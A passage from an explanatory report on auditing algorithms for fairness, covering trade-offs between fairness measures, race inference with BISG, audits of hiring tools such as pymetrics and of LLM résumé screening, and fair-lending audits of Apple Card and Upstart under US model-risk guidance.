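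Both sides' figures were correct. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) shows why in terms of the base rate, the share of a group that has the predicted outcome.

### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In a group of *N* loan applicants with a base rate of default *p*, *pN* would default and *(1 − p)N* would repay. The model correctly flags *(1 − FNR)pN* people and wrongly flags *FPR(1 − p)N*.

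If precision is, say, 60%, there are 40 wrong flags for every 60 correct ones. In general, the number of wrong flags is the number of correct flags multiplied by *(1 − precision)/precision*. So:

$$FPR\,(1-p)N = (1-FNR)\,pN \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

Dividing both sides by *(1 − p)N* gives Chouldechova's relation:

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}} \times (1-FNR)$$

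If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate, the last two terms are identical. Their false positive rates can then be equal only if their base rates are equal or the model never flags anyone wrongly.

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, and 40% of group A but 20% of group B would default. The bank could have either of these models:

| | Would default | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Precision | FNR | FPR |
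|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, group A | 400 | 400 | 240 | 60% | 40% | 160 of 600, or 27% |
| Model 1, group B | 200 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |
| Model 2, group A | 400 | 300 | 240 | 80% | 40% | 60 of 600, or 10% |
| Model 2, group B | 200 | 200 | 120 | 60% | 40% | 80 of 800, or 10% |

Under model 1, flagged people in both groups are equally likely to be reliable borrowers, but reliable borrowers in group A are far more likely to be refused than those in group B. Model 2 has equal error rates in both groups, but a flagged person in group B is twice as likely as one in group A to be a reliable borrower. Approval rates differ between the groups under both models. For these groups, only a model that predicted perfectly could have equal error rates and also make flagged people equally likely to be reliable borrowers.

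In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and false negative rates were equal across the two groups, the relation implies that the false positive rate would be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The observed gap was wider because the program also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

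Such a gap may still be unacceptable, because the unequal base rate may itself come from unfair treatment. For example, if a bank charged one group higher interest for the same risk, more of that group would default, and a model could be well calibrated to those default rates.

### Which measure suits which decision?

An auditor cannot demand equality on every measure, so someone has to decide which measure matters most. A good way to choose is to ask who a mistake would harm.

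| Decision | Measure to put first | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing whom to interview or hire | Selection rates, alongside validation | The main concern is access to jobs, and nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed |
| Refusing a loan or investigating a claim for fraud | False positive rate | The harm falls on reliable people whom the model flags |
| Offering extra care to high-risk patients | False negative rate | The harm falls on patients who need care but whom the model misses |
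| Setting an interest rate, or giving a doctor a patient's risk | Calibration | People use the number itself |

Chouldechova makes some of the same distinctions. She considers equal selection rates well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. Her analysis of unequal error rates applies where a high score leads to a penalty, and she points out that in some programmes a high score leads to help instead.

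*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) rejects equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. A group's false positive rate depends partly on its base rate, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that the model treats equally risky people differently. But it does show which group's reliable borrowers are more often misclassified as risky, and a regulator may care about that whatever the cause.

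An employer could equalise selection rates by choosing at random within each group, so an auditor also needs a validation study. Raghavan and Kim are particularly wary of developers who train a model to meet a selection-rate target, and suggest using the extra information available during development to test for more than selection rates.

Error rates also require outcomes, which auditors often lack. A bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor can check calibration only among those it approved. One remedy is for the bank to approve a small random sample of applicants just below the cut-off and track whether they repay, although it has to accept some losses. Hospitals usually know more about what happened to the patients they did not select, but treatment complicates the comparison. If a nurse's visits keep a high-risk patient out of hospital, the prediction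 will look like a false positive.

### What if nobody recorded race or sex?

All these measures require the auditor to know who belongs to which group. The simplest way to find out is to ask people. The US Guidelines direct employers to keep records by race and sex, and DirectEmployers (2026) reports that the government has extended its approval for this data collection to June 2029. The EU's AI Act allows some processing of sensitive data for bias testing.

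Many people don't answer, however. About 60% of applicants in Bommasani and colleagues' data had no recorded race. The researchers did not guess the missing entries. They expect their results to understate the total adverse impact, partly because many positions had too few answers to test. If people who expect discrimination are less willing to answer, the rates among those who do answer may also be unrepresentative.

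US auditors can instead estimate race from surname and address, commonly with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with the racial make-up of people who share the applicant's surname, taken from census data. It then adjusts those shares by how common it is for members of each race to live in the applicant's neighbourhood:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname, area}) \propto P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{race})$$

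Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are white, ignoring other groups. Suppose also that 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans live in the applicant's area, but only 1 in every 10,000 white Americans do. Multiplying 0.6 by 3 gives 1.8, and multiplying 0.4 by 1 gives 0.4, so the applicant's estimated chance of being Black is 1.8 divided by 2.2, or 82%. The method assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. It does not estimate sex, which auditors typically infer from first names.

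An auditor can then assign each applicant to their most likely race, or split each applicant between groups by probability. Under the second method, an applicant with an 82% chance of being Black and an 18% chance of being white counts as 0.82 of a person in the Black group and 0.18 in the white group. Either method can distort the measured gap between groups, even when the probabilities are accurate.

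Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two neighbourhoods. North has 800 Black and 200 white applicants, and South has 200 Black and 800 white. Suppose also that surnames add no information about race, so each applicant has an 80% chance of being Black in North and a 20% chance in South.

In case A, the bank approves 50% of Black applicants and 70% of white applicants in both neighbourhoods, so the true impact ratio is 0.71. It approves 540 applicants in North and 660 in South. The weighted estimate of the Black approval rate is (0.8 × 540 + 0.2 × 660) ÷ 1,000, or 56.4%. The same calculation for white applicants gives 63.6%. Because the weighting counts some white applicants' approvals as approvals of Black applicants in the same neighbourhood, the estimated ratio rises to 0.89, and the bank appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it fails it.

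In case B, the bank ignores race but approves 50% of applicants in North and 70% of applicants in South. The true approval rate is 54% for Black applicants and 66% for white applicants.

| | True ratio | Ratio with weights | Ratio with likelier race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: approval depends on race | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Case B: approval depends on neighbourhood | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

In case B, weighting gives the right answer, but assigning everyone to their more likely race changes the result from a pass to a failure. Weighting can also exaggerate a gap if Black applicants do better than white applicants within each neighbourhood.

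An auditor cannot determine which case applies from the inferred probabilities alone, but could find out by asking a random sample of applicants in each neighbourhood for their race. The gap between Black and white neighbours in the sample should be about 20 points in case A and almost zero in case B.

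## How are hiring systems audited, and what have audits found?

Researchers can audit hiring systems in three ways. They can send employers fictitious applications, vary the names and count the replies. Because they invent the applicants, they do not have to guess anyone's race. They can also examine a screening tool inside the company that builds it, or analyse records of its decisions about real applicants. Researchers have used both of these last two methods on the vendor pymetrics. It passed the audit inside the company, but researchers later found adverse impact in the records for about a tenth of the positions they could test.

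### Fictitious applications sent from outside

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They chose up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, each in a different county, and aimed to send every vacancy four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. They randomly assigned schools, work histories and other details so that differences in quality would average out.

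Within 30 days, employers had contacted 25.1% of the applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The impact ratio is 0.92, well above four-fifths, but with so many applications, chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap. An employer who treats people differently because of their names is engaging in disparate treatment, however small the average difference, so the four-fifths rule is the wrong test here.

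Companies also differed widely in how much they discriminated. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a method that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%, so about one of the 23 may be a mistake. Men and women had almost equal contact rates overall, but only because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

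This design shows that names affect which applicants get a call, but not whether a recruiter, software or both are responsible. Contact gaps varied little with which outside firm ran a company's hiring website, and Kline and colleagues take this as a sign that screening algorithms did not cause the differences between companies. Their experiment reveals even less about personality tests and similar assessments, because the researchers gave answers chosen to pass whenever an employer required one.

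Changing an applicant's name can't test a hiring tool that doesn't process names. An auditor needs access to the tool or its records instead.

### An audit inside the vendor

pymetrics screens applicants with short online games that are meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust and planning ability. An employer first asks at least 50 of its successful current employees to play. pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of other people in its database, and applicants who play like the employees get high scores.

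Before releasing a model, pymetrics tests it on a separate set of past players, typically more than 10,000, who have stated their race and sex. The model must satisfy the four-fifths rule. If no model both satisfies the rule and predicts well enough, pymetrics doesn't release one.

In summer 2020, researchers from Northeastern University checked whether the company really did this. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues (2021), in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, report what they found on five questions:

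| Question | What the auditors did | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? | Read the source code | Yes, for two sexes and five racial or ethnic groups |
| Do the models use race or sex as an input? | Read the code and inspected the training data | No |
| Could a dishonest employer obtain a biased model? | Supplied manipulated data about employees | They could not get a biased model past the tests |
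| Could a careless or malicious data scientist release one? | Examined the review procedure | The software allows it, but a second data scientist reviews a checklist of more than 100 questions |
| Does filling in missing game results distort the test? | Filled the gaps with other methods and repeated the test | Missing results differed by race and sex, but the impact ratio barely changed |

The auditors concluded that pymetrics "passed the audit", but they had agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job, or how pymetrics checks models already in use. They also assumed that the code and data they received were representative, although they watched an employee build and release a model as a check.

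pymetrics paid for the audit. Northeastern University's *Sponsored Research Agreement* set a price of $104,465, in three instalments that did not depend on the result. Wilson and colleagues say that the university received all the money before they delivered their findings. pymetrics could not edit those findings, but it had 30 days to read them before publication. If they were negative, it could start repairs and have the repairs mentioned. The lead auditor also promised not to take a job with a competitor, according to his web page *Algorithm Audits*.

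Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics but, according to the paper, did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The audit report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, is public except for a section on how pymetrics trains its models, which the auditors removed at the company's request.

These terms gave the auditors considerable freedom within the agreed scope, but the scope itself is a bigger problem for anyone relying on the result. pymetrics (2023) later wrote that an AI audit should work much like the safety tests of a new car before anyone drives it. The Northeastern team ran this kind of test on past players from many countries and jobs. They warned that these players might not resemble the applicants for a particular position. If they didn't, the team thought the company's later checks on real applicants would be a reasonable safeguard.

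### What happened to real applicants

Bommasani and colleagues obtained records of 4,197,168 applications that about 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. pymetrics could ask the researchers to remove confidential information but could not veto their findings.

The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. The audit firm BABL AI used the same threshold, 50 out of 100, in its later check of the tool, *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023). Employers probably rejected most applicants below this threshold without further review, since the average position received 2,404 applications.

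With all the positions pooled, every racial group's impact ratio was above 0.8, as researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported. The picture changed when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately:

| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Positions with adverse impact | 82 (10.62%) | 47 (5.32%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
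| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.70% | 18.53% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The positions with adverse impact were unusually popular, so about a tenth of positions drew 26% of Black applicants' applications. The researchers' public summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), mistakenly gives this figure as a share of Black applicants rather than of their applications.

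The results were worse for Black women. Positions with adverse impact against them made up 8.48% of those tested but received 43.84% of their applications. The 2020 audit could not have found this because it excluded combinations of race and sex.

Both studies can still be right. For example, a model could have an impact ratio of 0.85 among past players but 0.75 among real applicants if the job attracts white applicants who resemble its current staff more closely than the white players in the test set do. The 2020 audit also covered only the standard procedure, and pymetrics customised its process for some employers. Whatever the cause, the company's later checks did not prevent adverse impact in all these positions. An employer who read only the 2020 audit could easily have assumed that the tool would meet the four-fifths rule in use.

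The count of 82 positions is approximate. A significant z-test shows that two groups' rates differ, but it doesn't establish that the true ratio is below 0.8. Some positions with a true ratio of, say, 0.82 may have fallen below 0.8 by chance, and others with a true ratio of 0.78 may have ended up above it.

The missing answers about race are a bigger gap, because the other 974 positions had too few answers to test for adverse impact on Black applicants. The 10.62% figure therefore covers fewer than half of the positions in the records. pymetrics had told the 2020 auditors that more than 75% of players completed its survey of race and sex, but the later records give a race for only about 40% of applicants. Some employers do not let pymetrics ask, which may explain part of the difference.

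The records are also old, ending in December 2022, four months after another company acquired pymetrics. The tool may have changed since. Marketplace could not reach pymetrics for comment for its report *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Tools that read résumés or analyse video interviews may behave differently, and Bommasani and colleagues knew of no practical way to get similar data from other vendors.

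### Can one vendor shut someone out of many jobs?

The same records include people who applied to several employers that used pymetrics. Of the roughly 35,700 people who made four applications, about 10% received no recommendation. Of those who made exactly ten, the tool rejected 4% from all ten positions, but this is only about 20 of 522 people.

Some people will be rejected for every position they apply to even if the decisions are independent. Bommasani and colleagues therefore compare the observed rate with an independence baseline, the rate expected if each position kept its own rejection rate but the decisions were made independently. Suppose three positions have rejection rates of 40%, 50% and 30%. If the decisions are independent, 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 6%, of people who apply for all three will be rejected every time. If applicants are ranked in the same order for each position, the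 figure is 30%, because anyone rejected for the least selective position will also be rejected for the other two.

pymetrics rejected about 42% of applicants at an average position. At that rate, independent decisions would leave roughly 3% of people with four applications empty-handed, compared with the 10% observed. The researchers' own baseline is more precise, because it uses the rejection rates of the positions that people actually applied to. The observed rate was significantly above it for every number of applications they examined.

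pymetrics stored each person's game results and reused them for 330 days, so one bad session could affect their applications for almost a year. Forty-two of its models served more than one employer, and two employers using the same model would give an applicant the same score.

The researchers also calculated the baseline for the fictitious applications of Kline and colleagues, and it closely matched the observed rate. They suggest that the extra rejections may be distinctive to screening by a single vendor. This comparison is weaker than it seems because the fictitious résumés were meant to be equally appealing, so no invented applicant had a reason to be rejected everywhere. Real applicants differ in ability, and a weak one might be rejected repeatedly even if every employer used its own recruiters. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality. A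 better comparison would follow real people through screening by several unrelated vendors.

The researchers also simulated wider job searches by running 939 people's game results through 495 models. Each person got a recommendation from at least 52 models, so nobody would have been rejected by all of them. But people don't apply for every job. When the researchers limited each person to a plausible range of jobs, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

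Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that shared hiring algorithms leave more people without work. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and both rank them A, B, C. The first firm hires A, and the second hires B because A is taken. One person is left without a job, as would also happen if the firms had ranked the candidates differently. A shared algorithm may change who is left without a job, but not how many people are. They add that bias may be easier to find when every outcome depends on a single ranking.

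This argument is convincing about the total number of people without jobs, but it does not show that a shared tool rejects the right people. If the tool measures the wrong thing, it will keep rejecting the same applicants by mistake.

### Does the tool measure anything relevant to the job?

A high pymetrics score means that someone plays the games like the employer's successful staff. Neither that nor a good impact ratio shows that high scorers do the job better, and the two studies of pymetrics provide no evidence that they do. Wilson and colleagues received a confidential presentation of the company's validation studies and urged it to publish the results, but as computer scientists they did not feel qualified to judge the games.

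A full validation study is slow because it compares scores with later job performance. It is quicker to test whether the tool gives consistent scores. If two versions of the same résumé get very different personality scores, at least one of the scores is wrong. However, consistent scores can still fail to predict job performance.

*An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) tested the stability of scores from Humantic AI and Crystal, two products that infer personality from a résumé or social media profile. The researchers bought ordinary subscriptions for about $3,000 in total, submitted volunteers' documents in different forms and calculated rank correlations between the scores. A correlation of 1 means the tool ranked people in the same order both times, and 0 means the two orders were unrelated. The researchers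 used a textbook standard for decisions about individuals, which requires a correlation of at least 0.90 and preferably 0.95.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| Nothing, but a month passed | 1.00 | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile used instead of résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| LinkedIn profile read again 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

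The ranges show how the figures vary across personality traits. The low figures in the third row are the most damaging, because both vendors treat a résumé and a LinkedIn profile as interchangeable. Humantic AI's figures in that row come from only 27 people, whose résumés did not mention LinkedIn. The last row is weaker evidence, since some people may have rewritten their profiles in the meantime.

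For two people, Crystal's score for "steadiness" rose from about 30 to about 60 when the résumé was a PDF instead of plain text, and for two others it roughly halved. If a résumé contained an email address and a link to a LinkedIn profile, Humantic AI connected the two and gave the same personality to any later résumé with that email address, however different the contents.

Crystal's median scores hardly changed during these tests, because the rises and falls cancelled out. An auditor who compared only group averages would probably have found nothing wrong. Rhea and colleagues concluded that neither product was valid for high-stakes decisions. The tests ended in September 2021, so they do not show how the current versions behave.

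Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to cooperate. The researchers declined the offer because they wanted to stay neutral, and so gave up possible access to the model and its training data. Without that access, they could still show that the scores were inconsistent, but they could not explain why.

### Language models that read résumés

Many hiring managers now use language models to grade résumés, according to *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Changing the name on a résumé is again a useful test, because these models read the name. Researchers can also run this test on a model without involving an employer.

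In 2024, Wilson and Caliskan (a different Wilson) tested models that match résumés to vacancies and found racial and gender disparities, according to *Can AI Judge You?* (2026). The same year, Gaebler and co-workers proposed using fictitious applications as a general way to audit language models, and the models they tested modestly favoured women, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026).

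Later results are mixed. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) applied the paired method of Kline and colleagues to 14 language models, with 24,024 pairs for each. Only one model favoured white names. Reported gaps in favour of Black names ranged from 0.4 to 3.0 percentage points, and models that favoured Black names also tended to favour women's names. But a large experiment by An and co-workers (2025), described in *Can AI Judge You?*, found higher scores for women's names and lower scores for Black men's names.

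*Who Gets the Callback?* (2025) asked models to choose between an equally qualified man and woman for jobs in 332,044 real Indian advertisements. Ministral chose the woman 1.4% of the time, while Gemma chose her 87.3% of the time.

The choice of model accounts for some of this disagreement. Newer models may also differ from older ones because developers trained them differently, so a result from 2024 is a poor guide to a model released in 2026. The design of the experiments accounts for more of the disagreement.

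Audits reach different conclusions partly because they measure different outcomes. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* found that models were up to three times as likely to hire a woman as a man with the same résumé, yet recommended lower pay for her, about 89 cents for every dollar offered to the man in some models. A study that measured only hiring would have found bias against men and missed the bias against women in pay.

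Forcing a model to choose between candidates can also turn a small preference into a large gap in selection rates. Suppose a model gives a woman's résumé 81 points out of 100 and a man's identical résumé 80. If the employer interviews everyone above 75, both get an interview and the impact ratio is 1. If a researcher makes the model pick one of them, it may pick the woman every time. This is probably one reason for the extreme rates in *Who Gets the Callback?*, and it means those rates do not predict what would happen to applicants whom a model scores one at a time.

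The order in which a model sees the résumés can also skew an audit's results. Suppose a model has no preference between men and women but picks whichever résumé comes first 70% of the time. If the woman comes first in 60% of the pairs, the model will pick her in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%, of them. A researcher would find an 8-point gap in favour of women that comes entirely from the order. Showing every pair in both orders removes this problem, which is serious in practice. *Can AI Judge You?* cites a 2026 experiment by Vohra and Ravikiran in which ties and order preferences were about as large as the demographic effects.

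The wording of the instructions can also change a model's answers. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, which tested models in a Japanese setting, suggests that even the direction of gender bias may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job advertisement. An auditor should use the employer's own instructions and advertisements, because results obtained with different ones may not carry over.

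An average gap of zero can also be misleading. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs a model accepts only the Black-named applicant 50 times and only the white-named applicant 50 times. The acceptance rates are equal, but in 100 pairs the model made different decisions on résumés that were identical except for the name. An auditor can submit the same résumé twice under the same name to estimate how many of those differences are random variation.

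In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) examined nearly one million résumé summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely the same but the evaluative language varied, mostly in extreme cases. When another model used the summaries to make simulated hiring decisions, its decisions were unstable in both directions rather than consistently worse for one group. The researchers warn that ordinary fairness audits might miss this instability.

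Even a perfect experiment of this kind tests only whether the name matters. It cannot detect a penalty for employment gaps, because both versions of the résumé have the same gap. To detect that, an auditor needs the employer's records of real applicants, their scores and the final decisions, separated by position.

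## How are credit and insurance models audited?

Lenders find out within a few years whether they chose the right borrowers, because borrowers either repay or default, while an employer may never find out whether its screening software picked the right people. US banks have long used repayment records to test whether their models predict losses. Auditors can use the same records to test whether a model disadvantages a protected group more than the business needs it to, but they disagree much more about how to do this than about how to test loss predictions.

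### How banks check their own models

In April 2011 two US regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), told banks how to control the models they rely on. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually known as SR 11-7, explains that banks can suffer losses when a model contains an error, or when staff misuse a sound model or misunderstand its limits.

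SR 11-7 divides validation into three parts:

- **Conceptual soundness:** The validator reads the documentation and judges whether the design and the choice of variables make sense. For example, a validator might object to a loan model that uses the brand of an applicant's phone if nobody can explain what it has to do with repayment.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** The validator checks that staff use the model as intended, and that it still works as products, customers and markets change.
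- **Outcomes analysis:** The validator compares predictions with results, using a period that the developers did not use to build the model. If the model predicted that 5% of borrowers would default and 9% did, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild it.

Validators should generally have no responsibility for building or using the model and no stake in the outcome of the validation. They also need enough influence to get the model changed. Banks were expected to review every model at least once a year, including those bought from vendors.

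### What changed in 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three parts of validation but leaves much more for each bank to decide.

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
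|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All supervised banks, in proportion to their size and use of models | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
| Independence | Validators generally have no part in development or use | Reviewers need "sufficient independence", but rigour matters more than how the bank organises the work |
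| Use before validation | Not addressed in the regulators' summary | Acceptable in some cases, such as urgent need, with extra controls |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Outside the scope |

Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the 2026 guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance still covers other machine learning, such as a model that a bank trains on past loans to predict default, however complex that model is. It does not cover a bank's use of a language model to read applications and recommend decisions. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, a commentary in American Banker, complained that bankers would have to work out many of the risks of AI agents for themselves.

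The OCC (2026) has written a framework to help its examiners evaluate generative and agentic AI, including in credit decisions. Under the framework, risk depends on what could go wrong and how freely the system can act. A simple program that can move money may therefore need tighter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The OCC uses the term "Super Intelligence" for AI in general, following an executive order published in October 2026.

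Tolomia (2026) reported in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* that the OCC and the Federal Reserve were questioning banks about AI vendors and kill switches during routine examinations. State regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions, documents and risk tiers for examining AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

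This validation work mainly protects the bank. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", so a model that predicts default accurately could pass validation while rejecting applicants from one group far more often than another. A bank needs a fair-lending audit to find and assess that gap.

### The four steps of a fair-lending audit

1. The auditor checks whether any input stands in for a protected trait.
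2. The auditor measures differences between groups in approvals and prices.
3. The lender shows that the model serves a legitimate business need, such as predicting default.
4. The auditor searches for a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model that meets the same need with a smaller gap.

Step 1 tests for disparate treatment. The other steps follow the disparate impact doctrine, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau stopped applying under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 2026. The two best-known public cases predate that change, and step 2 differed greatly between them.

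### Apple Card: comparing similar applicants

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar gap in his own household. Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits within days.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Apple Card lending. Its staff read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, which estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant. In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the department said that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and that it found no evidence of disparate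 treatment or disparate impact.

The bank could also explain its decision on each person who had complained to the regulator. Spouses who shared their money often had different credit records. For example, only one of them might be named on the mortgage.

The regulator did find fault with how the bank treated its customers. A customer service agent could not explain the entrepreneur's result. US law required lenders to explain refusals but not the size of a credit limit. Customers also had to wait six months to appeal, a rule the bank dropped after the complaints.

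The regression was a good test of whether the bank treated similar men and women alike, but a weaker test of whether its criteria created an avoidable gap. Suppose a bank approves 90% of applicants with long credit histories and 50% of those with short ones, regardless of sex. If 800 of 1,000 men and 500 of 1,000 women have long histories, the bank approves 820 men and 700 women, an impact ratio of 0.85.

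A regression that holds credit history constant would find no effect of sex in this example. But the bank might predict repayment just as well with a variable that disadvantages fewer women, such as on-time rent payments. The regulator's account of its analysis does not include overall approval rates for men and women or describe a search for another model, so readers cannot tell whether Apple Card had this kind of gap.

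### Upstart: looking for proxies

Upstart's online platform uses a model to assess and price loans for banks and investors, partly from information about applicants' education. In 2020 two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, raised concerns that using education data would harm communities of color. Upstart and the two groups appointed a law firm, Relman Colfax, as an independent monitor to audit the company. The firm worked with statisticians and published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

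Before the testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by their graduates' average income. It also adjusted the incomes so that colleges where one minority group made up most of the students would not rank lower on average.

To look for proxies, the monitor built models to predict borrowers' sex and age from Upstart's inputs. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) reports the results as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive predictions that were correct with the share of true cases the model found.

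| | Guessing from the group's share of borrowers | Best model using Upstart's inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Aged 62 or over | 0.06 | 0.56 |

The monitor considered the improvement for sex too small to matter, but the inputs clearly contained information about age. This is common in lending, because older people have had more time to build a credit history.

An input can be related to age and still improve predictions for other reasons. The monitor therefore trained Upstart's model separately on borrowers under 62 and on older borrowers, with and without the suspect inputs. If an input were useful only for telling older borrowers from younger ones, it would not improve predictions within either group. The inputs did improve them, so the monitor concluded that they were probably not just proxies for age.

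Upstart caps the values of some inputs as a precaution. A lender might count any account older than ten years as ten years old, which makes it harder for the model to single out the oldest applicants. The monitor recommended a stricter cap on less traditional inputs such as graduation year, and Upstart adopted it.

This method examines inputs one at a time, so it can miss a proxy that the model creates by combining them. For example, degree type and college location might each reveal little about race but could reveal much more together. The monitor acknowledged that it could not rule this out.

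### Upstart: measuring the gap

Unlike New York's regulator, the monitor compared groups without controlling for creditworthiness. It reasoned that even a legitimate credit criterion might have a less discriminatory substitute. It searched for alternatives if a difference was statistically significant and the impact ratio was below 0.90, which is stricter than the four-fifths (0.80) threshold.

Interest rates are amounts rather than yes-or-no decisions, so they need a different measure. The monitor used the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average rates divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of rates among all applicants. If one group pays 21% on average, another pays 19% and the standard deviation is 8 points, the result is 2/8, or 0.25. The monitor's threshold was 0.30, so this gap would not have led to a search.

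Black applicants' impact ratio for approvals was below the 0.90 threshold in early 2021 and again in early 2022. No other group the monitor tested fell below the threshold, and no difference in interest rates exceeded 0.30. For step 3, the monitor assumed that Upstart could show a business need for predicting default and early repayment, then began to search for an alternative.

### Two models with nearly the same accuracy

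Such a search can succeed because models with similar accuracy may make different mistakes. Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for loans, and 250 of the 2,000 would default. The bank can afford 1,260 loans and has two models to choose from:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants approved | 700 | 660 |
| Black applicants approved | 560 | 600 |
| Impact ratio | 0.80 | 0.91 |
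| Defaults among the 1,260 loans | 50 | 53 |
| Accuracy | 70.5% | 70.2% |

Accuracy here is the share of applicants the model classifies correctly, by approving those who would repay or refusing those who would default. Model B might leave out an input that improves predictions only slightly but counts against many Black applicants. Model B reduces the approval gap from 14 percentage points to 6 and results in three more defaults for the bank.

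Whether three defaults matter depends on the business. If the bank earns $500 on each good loan and loses $5,000 on each default, its profit falls from $355,000 to $338,500, or by about 5%. A lender could reasonably call the same change a trivial loss of accuracy or a noticeable loss of profit.

### How much accuracy must a lender give up?

Upstart's monitor used a computer search to try many combinations of inputs and settings. It rejected alternatives that created a significant new gap for another protected group or made an existing one significantly worse. Two candidates received the most attention:

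| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in prediction error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Loan offers accepted | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of banks and investors | 3.6% less | 12.2% less |
| Ability to predict default | Essentially the same | Missed more defaulters, but wrongly flagged fewer good borrowers |

Models 2 and 4 both narrowed the approval gap for Black applicants. Model 4 brought every group's impact ratio to at least 0.90, but the monitor judged its loss of accuracy too large and would probably have recommended Model 2. But Upstart replaced the model the monitor was testing before the analysis was finished. The monitor therefore never checked whether an alternative would predict risk meaningfully less well for another protected group, which its own conditions ruled out.

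The monitor then recommended a general rule for deciding whether an alternative model is accurate enough. A model's error varies from one set of borrowers to another, so any company that adopts a model accepts some uncertainty. The monitor estimated that Upstart's average error could easily have been 10 points higher or lower on different data, and it considered an alternative good enough if its average error fell within that range.

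Upstart preferred to compare the two models directly on the same borrowers. A hypothetical example shows why the two methods can disagree:

| Test set | Error of current model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 93 | 3 |
| 2 | 100 | 103 | 3 |
| 3 | 110 | 112 | 2 |
| 4 | 95 | 98 | 3 |
| 5 | 105 | 109 | 4 |
| Average | 100 | 103 | 3 |

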